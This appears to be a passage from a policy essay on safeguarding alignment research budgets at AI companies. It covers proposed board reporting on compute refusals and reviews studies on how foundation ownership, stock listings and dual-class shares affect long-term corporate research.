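Some differences in refusal rates will be due to chance. If research leaders refused alignment requests at the same 20% rate as everyone else's, and each decision was independent, the alignment teams would see six or more refusals out of 20 about a fifth of the time, and nine or more only about 1% of the time. So directors should take little notice of six refusals in a quarter but should ask about nine.

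The alignment teams have also filled only 70% of their posts, and their researchers spend 75% of their time on their own work. The teams therefore get about 53% of the research time they are budgeted for, compared with about 86% for other teams and 81% for the alignment teams a year ago.

The rows on requests and use help directors catch exaggeration. A team leader who expects cuts may ask for twice as many chips as the team needs, which inflates the refusal rate. If the team then left many of its chips idle, directors would have reason to doubt the complaint, but here it used 97% of them. A team that has given up asking poses the opposite problem. Its refusal rate would look fine, but it would make fewer requests.

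Under the table, the page should list the largest refusals and delays, who decided on each, and why. Anthropic already publishes some notes of this kind. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company moved the target for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to focus the resources on another goal. The projects seem to concern security more than alignment, but a director who read the note would learn how long the delay was and why it happened. A research leader could write a similar note about an alignment experiment in two minutes.

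The infrastructure and personnel departments should supply the numbers, because research leaders would otherwise be reporting on their own decisions. An internal auditor could check a few requests each quarter against the original messages. The page should end with a paragraph by the head of alignment research, and the chief executive should not be able to edit that paragraph. The head of alignment research should send the page to the directors, the mission guardian and the chief executive at the same time.

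The directors should also agree in advance what will prompt them to act. For example, they could agree to meet the alignment teams' leader without the chief executive if those teams did at least twice as badly as other teams on three of the measures for two quarters in a row. A false alarm would take about an hour of the directors' time.

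## Whether control by foundations or founders changes research spending in other industries

Regular reports to the board could show whether guardians protect research at AI companies, but only after years. In other industries, foundations and founders have controlled companies for decades, and economists have compared those companies with others.

Most of these economists measured how long companies survive, how much they invest, or how many patents they obtain, and none of them looked at anything like alignment research. A company can also raise its total research spending while cutting long-term research, and a study that measured only the total would miss the cut. Suppose a company's research budget rises from $100 million to $150 million, while the share for projects lasting more than five years falls from 10% to 5%. Those projects now get $7.5 million instead of $10 million.

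### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark and elsewhere

An industrial foundation is an independent nonprofit whose main goal is to preserve a business. A founder usually creates one by giving it shares in an existing company. Like other nonprofits, it has no owners who could demand dividends or sell it. Such foundations are especially common in Denmark, where one controls the drug company Novo Nordisk.

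*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees to the others' 38, so the paper also compares them with other large companies and with family companies.

Foundation-owned companies had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% for other companies. These figures overstate the difference, because founders often set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, and companies that failed before then are never counted as foundation-owned. But there was still a gap among companies that reached the age of 30. By 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others.

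The table shows how foundation-owned companies differed from each comparison group after Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability and industry. The long-termism index runs from 0 to 1 and combines nine measures of investment, employment and financing.

| Measure | Against all other companies | Against other large companies | Against family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assets financed by owners' money | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
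| Managers leaving per company each year | 0.070 fewer | 0.077 fewer | 0.027 fewer |
| Long-termism index | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |
| Investment part of the index | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

These companies had less debt and kept their managers longer, but they scored lower on investment than other large companies. The research part of the investment score records only whether a company reports any research and development (R&D) costs, not how much it spends, and many unlisted companies don't report them. The study therefore can't establish whether foundations raise total research spending, and it has no data on what the companies researched.

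The results after a loss are more discouraging for research. The long-termism score fell further in foundation-owned companies than in family companies. Managers also became more likely to leave, and foundation-owned companies lost their usual advantage over all other companies in keeping them. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation boards may find it easier to replace managers than families do, since a family would have to replace its own members. These boards therefore seem willing to act against managers, but here they were responding to poor profits, which any director can see in the accounts.

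In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) matched foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry, using an international sample of 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable, and each year they invested about 1.1 percentage points more of their assets, against an average of 7.6%. But Schröder and Thomsen describe this difference as capital expenditure, and they counted R&D only in a measure that combines it with capital expenditure, so the result doesn't show whether foundation-owned companies spent more on research.

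Copenhagen Business School, where both of them work, says on its website that foundation-owned companies invest more in R&D. That may be true, but neither study establishes it.

There are other reasons for caution. Founders may choose a foundation because their company already thinks long-term, in which case the foundation would result from the long horizon rather than cause it. Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the Danish research. Samples also tend to be small. In an article for Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the brewer Carlsberg, Thomsen very roughly estimates that the world has 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies.

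### A newspaper with a trust behind it

Averages like these can't show what a controlling foundation or trust does when the activity it is meant to protect becomes too expensive. The Guardian, a British newspaper on Schröder and Thomsen's list of companies controlled by foundations or trusts, provides an example. Its owner, the Scott Trust, dates from 1936 and exists to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity.

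The newsroom is the costly activity here. As print advertising declined, the trust's investments covered the paper's losses for years. In 2015–16 the paper's publisher had an operating loss of about £57 million. The investments were worth roughly £750 million, enough to cover losses of that size for about 13 years, ignoring any returns. Managers decided not to use them up and set out to cut costs by a fifth within three years. The publisher reported a small operating profit for 2018–19, after cutting about 450 jobs, about 120 of them in editorial.

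The trust's money gave the newsroom time to find new income, much of it from readers, but the newsroom still faced cuts. An ordinary owner might have cut sooner and deeper, or sold the paper. The trust also had a reason other than profit to limit losses, since a newspaper that exhausts its endowment loses its independence.

The trust was less protective of the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, a much smaller company, although journalists had gone on strike to prevent the sale. The trustees believed that the sale would bring the Observer new investment, and the trust's core purpose names the Guardian but not the Observer. This is only one case, but it shows that a trust can follow its stated purpose while giving up something that many staff consider part of the mission. The legal purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI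 likewise don't name an alignment team or a research budget.

### What happens to research when a company lists

The Guardian's trust has no outside shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic's trust has had many since the company listed in November 2026, and OpenAI may list too. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies were less profitable and added less to their fixed assets than unlisted ones, perhaps because outside shareholders wanted earnings sooner.

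Research on ordinary companies suggests that going public can change what they invent without reducing how much. *Going Public* (2015), a study in the Journal of Marketing Research, predicts that newly listed companies will introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs, because they have more money and face more pressure for quick results. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) reports that the study found this pattern.

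*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) provides the most careful estimate. It compares companies that listed with companies that filed to list in the same year but withdrew. A simple comparison of companies before and after listing would mislead, because they often list just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably look worse even if they stayed private. A working version, Bernstein (2011), covers filings from 1985 to 2003 by 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew.

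Companies that went public might still differ from those that withdrew their filings, since companies with the best prospects may be the most likely to go ahead. Bernstein addressed this by using movements in the NASDAQ stock index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw, but has little to do with the quality of any one company's research. Companies that filed just before the worst market returns of their year were about 11 percentage points less likely to go public.

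Suppose, as an invented example, that the companies that met a falling market later produced patents with 4.4% more citations, on average, than the other companies. Only 11 in 100 changed their plans because of the market, so those 11 must account for the whole difference. Listing would then reduce citations by 4.4% ÷ 0.11 = 40%.

The method works only if market movements affect later inventions solely through the decision to list. To check this, Bernstein looked at market returns just after companies had decided. If the market influenced research in some other way, those returns should also have predicted later inventions, but they didn't.

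Bernstein measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field. Over the five years after companies filed to go public, listing reduced this measure by about 40% (about 50% in the 2011 version) but didn't change the number of patents. Companies' most-cited patents also got worse, so the decline didn't come only from adding weak patents. Companies also concentrated on a narrower set of technologies.

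These results are about what companies study. Patent counts are a poor measure of research budgets, so total spending may have risen even as the work became more conventional.

### Why the inventions became less original

In the 2011 version, inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company if it went public. At the companies that went public, the inventors who left had previously produced better patents than those who stayed.

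Their departure can't explain the whole decline. Listing also caused a drop of about 48% in the quality of patents by inventors who stayed. The same version's main estimate for whole companies was slightly smaller, at about 44%, partly because new recruits produced better patents than the inventors who had stayed. Bernstein doesn't calculate what share of the decline came from departures, which would be hard because losing a brilliant colleague may make the remaining inventors less inventive.

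Listed companies offset some of the loss by buying other companies. Patents acquired this way made up almost a third of their portfolios over the five years and were better than the ones they produced themselves. An AI company would find it harder to replace alignment research through acquisitions, because much of that work requires access to its own unreleased models.

Bernstein also looked for signs that pressure from investors caused the decline. A chief executive who also chairs the board can usually resist such pressure better (Andrews 2013). Patent quality fell much less at companies where one person held both jobs, and fewer inventors left. This is some of the best evidence that protecting managers from shareholders preserves ambitious research. But companies that combine the two jobs may differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether those chief executives spent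 more on research.

*IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein, 2012) warns against concluding that stock market listings are bad for innovation overall. The hope of listing may encourage people to start inventive companies, and inventors who leave listed companies may do good work elsewhere.

### Founders with extra votes

Founders can protect themselves from shareholders more directly by keeping shares with extra votes, as Anthropic's have. Companies with such shares are usually called dual-class companies. Adams and Ferreira (2026) found in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that the proportion of American companies listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the recent ones are founder-led, venture-backed technology companies.

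The usual argument for giving founders extra votes is that they may see the value of an idea years before investors do. But as Adams and Ferreira point out, any arrangement that protects founders does so whether or not they are right. A founder with secure control could spend ten years supporting an alignment project or pursuing a mistaken plan for the next model.

Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others do. If they don't stay longer, an alignment team can't assume that founders' votes will keep a sympathetic chief executive in place. Adams and Ferreira also consider the evidence inconclusive on whether dual-class shares make companies more or less valuable.

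The evidence on innovation is somewhat more encouraging. Baran, Forst and Via (2023), in *Dual‐class share structure and innovation*, matched dual-class companies with ordinary ones that had similar defences against takeovers. Companies whose insiders had disproportionate control obtained more patents, and those patents were better and more creative. The creativity measure counts how many industries a patent affects, according to an earlier summary of the work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (2018).

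Baran and colleagues also found that these companies used their research money more efficiently, so they may have obtained more patents without a larger budget. The results are therefore better evidence about the quality and direction of research than about total spending. They are also associations, which may partly arise because founders of unusually inventive companies can persuade investors to accept weaker voting rights.

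The benefits were concentrated in companies that were short of money and in highly competitive industries, and they disappeared within ten years of listing. Anthropic's founders could keep their majority for much longer.

### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

AI companies compete intensely and need enormous amounts of outside money, so they resemble the companies for which Baran and colleagues found the largest benefits. Founder control may well help them pursue research that investors would consider too risky. But a bold new way to make models more capable and a bold new alignment method would both count as innovation in such a study, and executives would find the capability research easier to justify.

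The Danish companies are a worse match. They combine long horizons with low debt, and Thomsen and colleagues think that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash. Anthropic's directors can be patient about research, but its compute suppliers will still expect payment on time.

An industrial foundation also has a different aim from an AI company's guardian. It mainly wants the company to survive, so it has good reason to support a drug that will take 15 years to reach the market but that the company will eventually sell. Much of the benefit of alignment research would go to people outside the company, so even clear proof that foundations increase long-term R&D would not show whether they would support alignment research.

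Compute further weakens the comparison with AI companies because executives can reassign it quickly. A drug company that abandons a line of research has to close laboratories and dismiss specialists, which takes months and attracts attention. The long horizons that economists observe in such industries may come partly from the difficulty of changing course rather than from the owner. Anyone trying to protect alignment research at an AI company can't rely on that difficulty, because chips that run an alignment experiment one day can train the next model the following day.

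Fast reallocation would also not show up in the measures that economists have used. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute, including $500 million on long-horizon alignment, and then moves $400 million from alignment to its next model. Its research spending is still $10 billion, and its patents might even improve. A study that relied on annual accounts or patent counts would find no harm, although the alignment teams had lost four-fifths of their compute.

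Intense competition probably makes the pressure in Bernstein's study stronger at AI companies, while the founders' votes and the Trust's board seats should make it weaker at Anthropic. Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger. In Bernstein's data, the difference in patent quality became clear only from the second year after filing. For Anthropic, that would mean late 2027 at the earliest, though it could reallocate its chips much sooner.

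Researchers could also leave sooner, since a stock market listing makes it easier for them to sell their shares. An inventor who left one of the companies Bernstein studied could often continue their work elsewhere, but an alignment researcher who left to work independently would lose routine access to the company's newest models.
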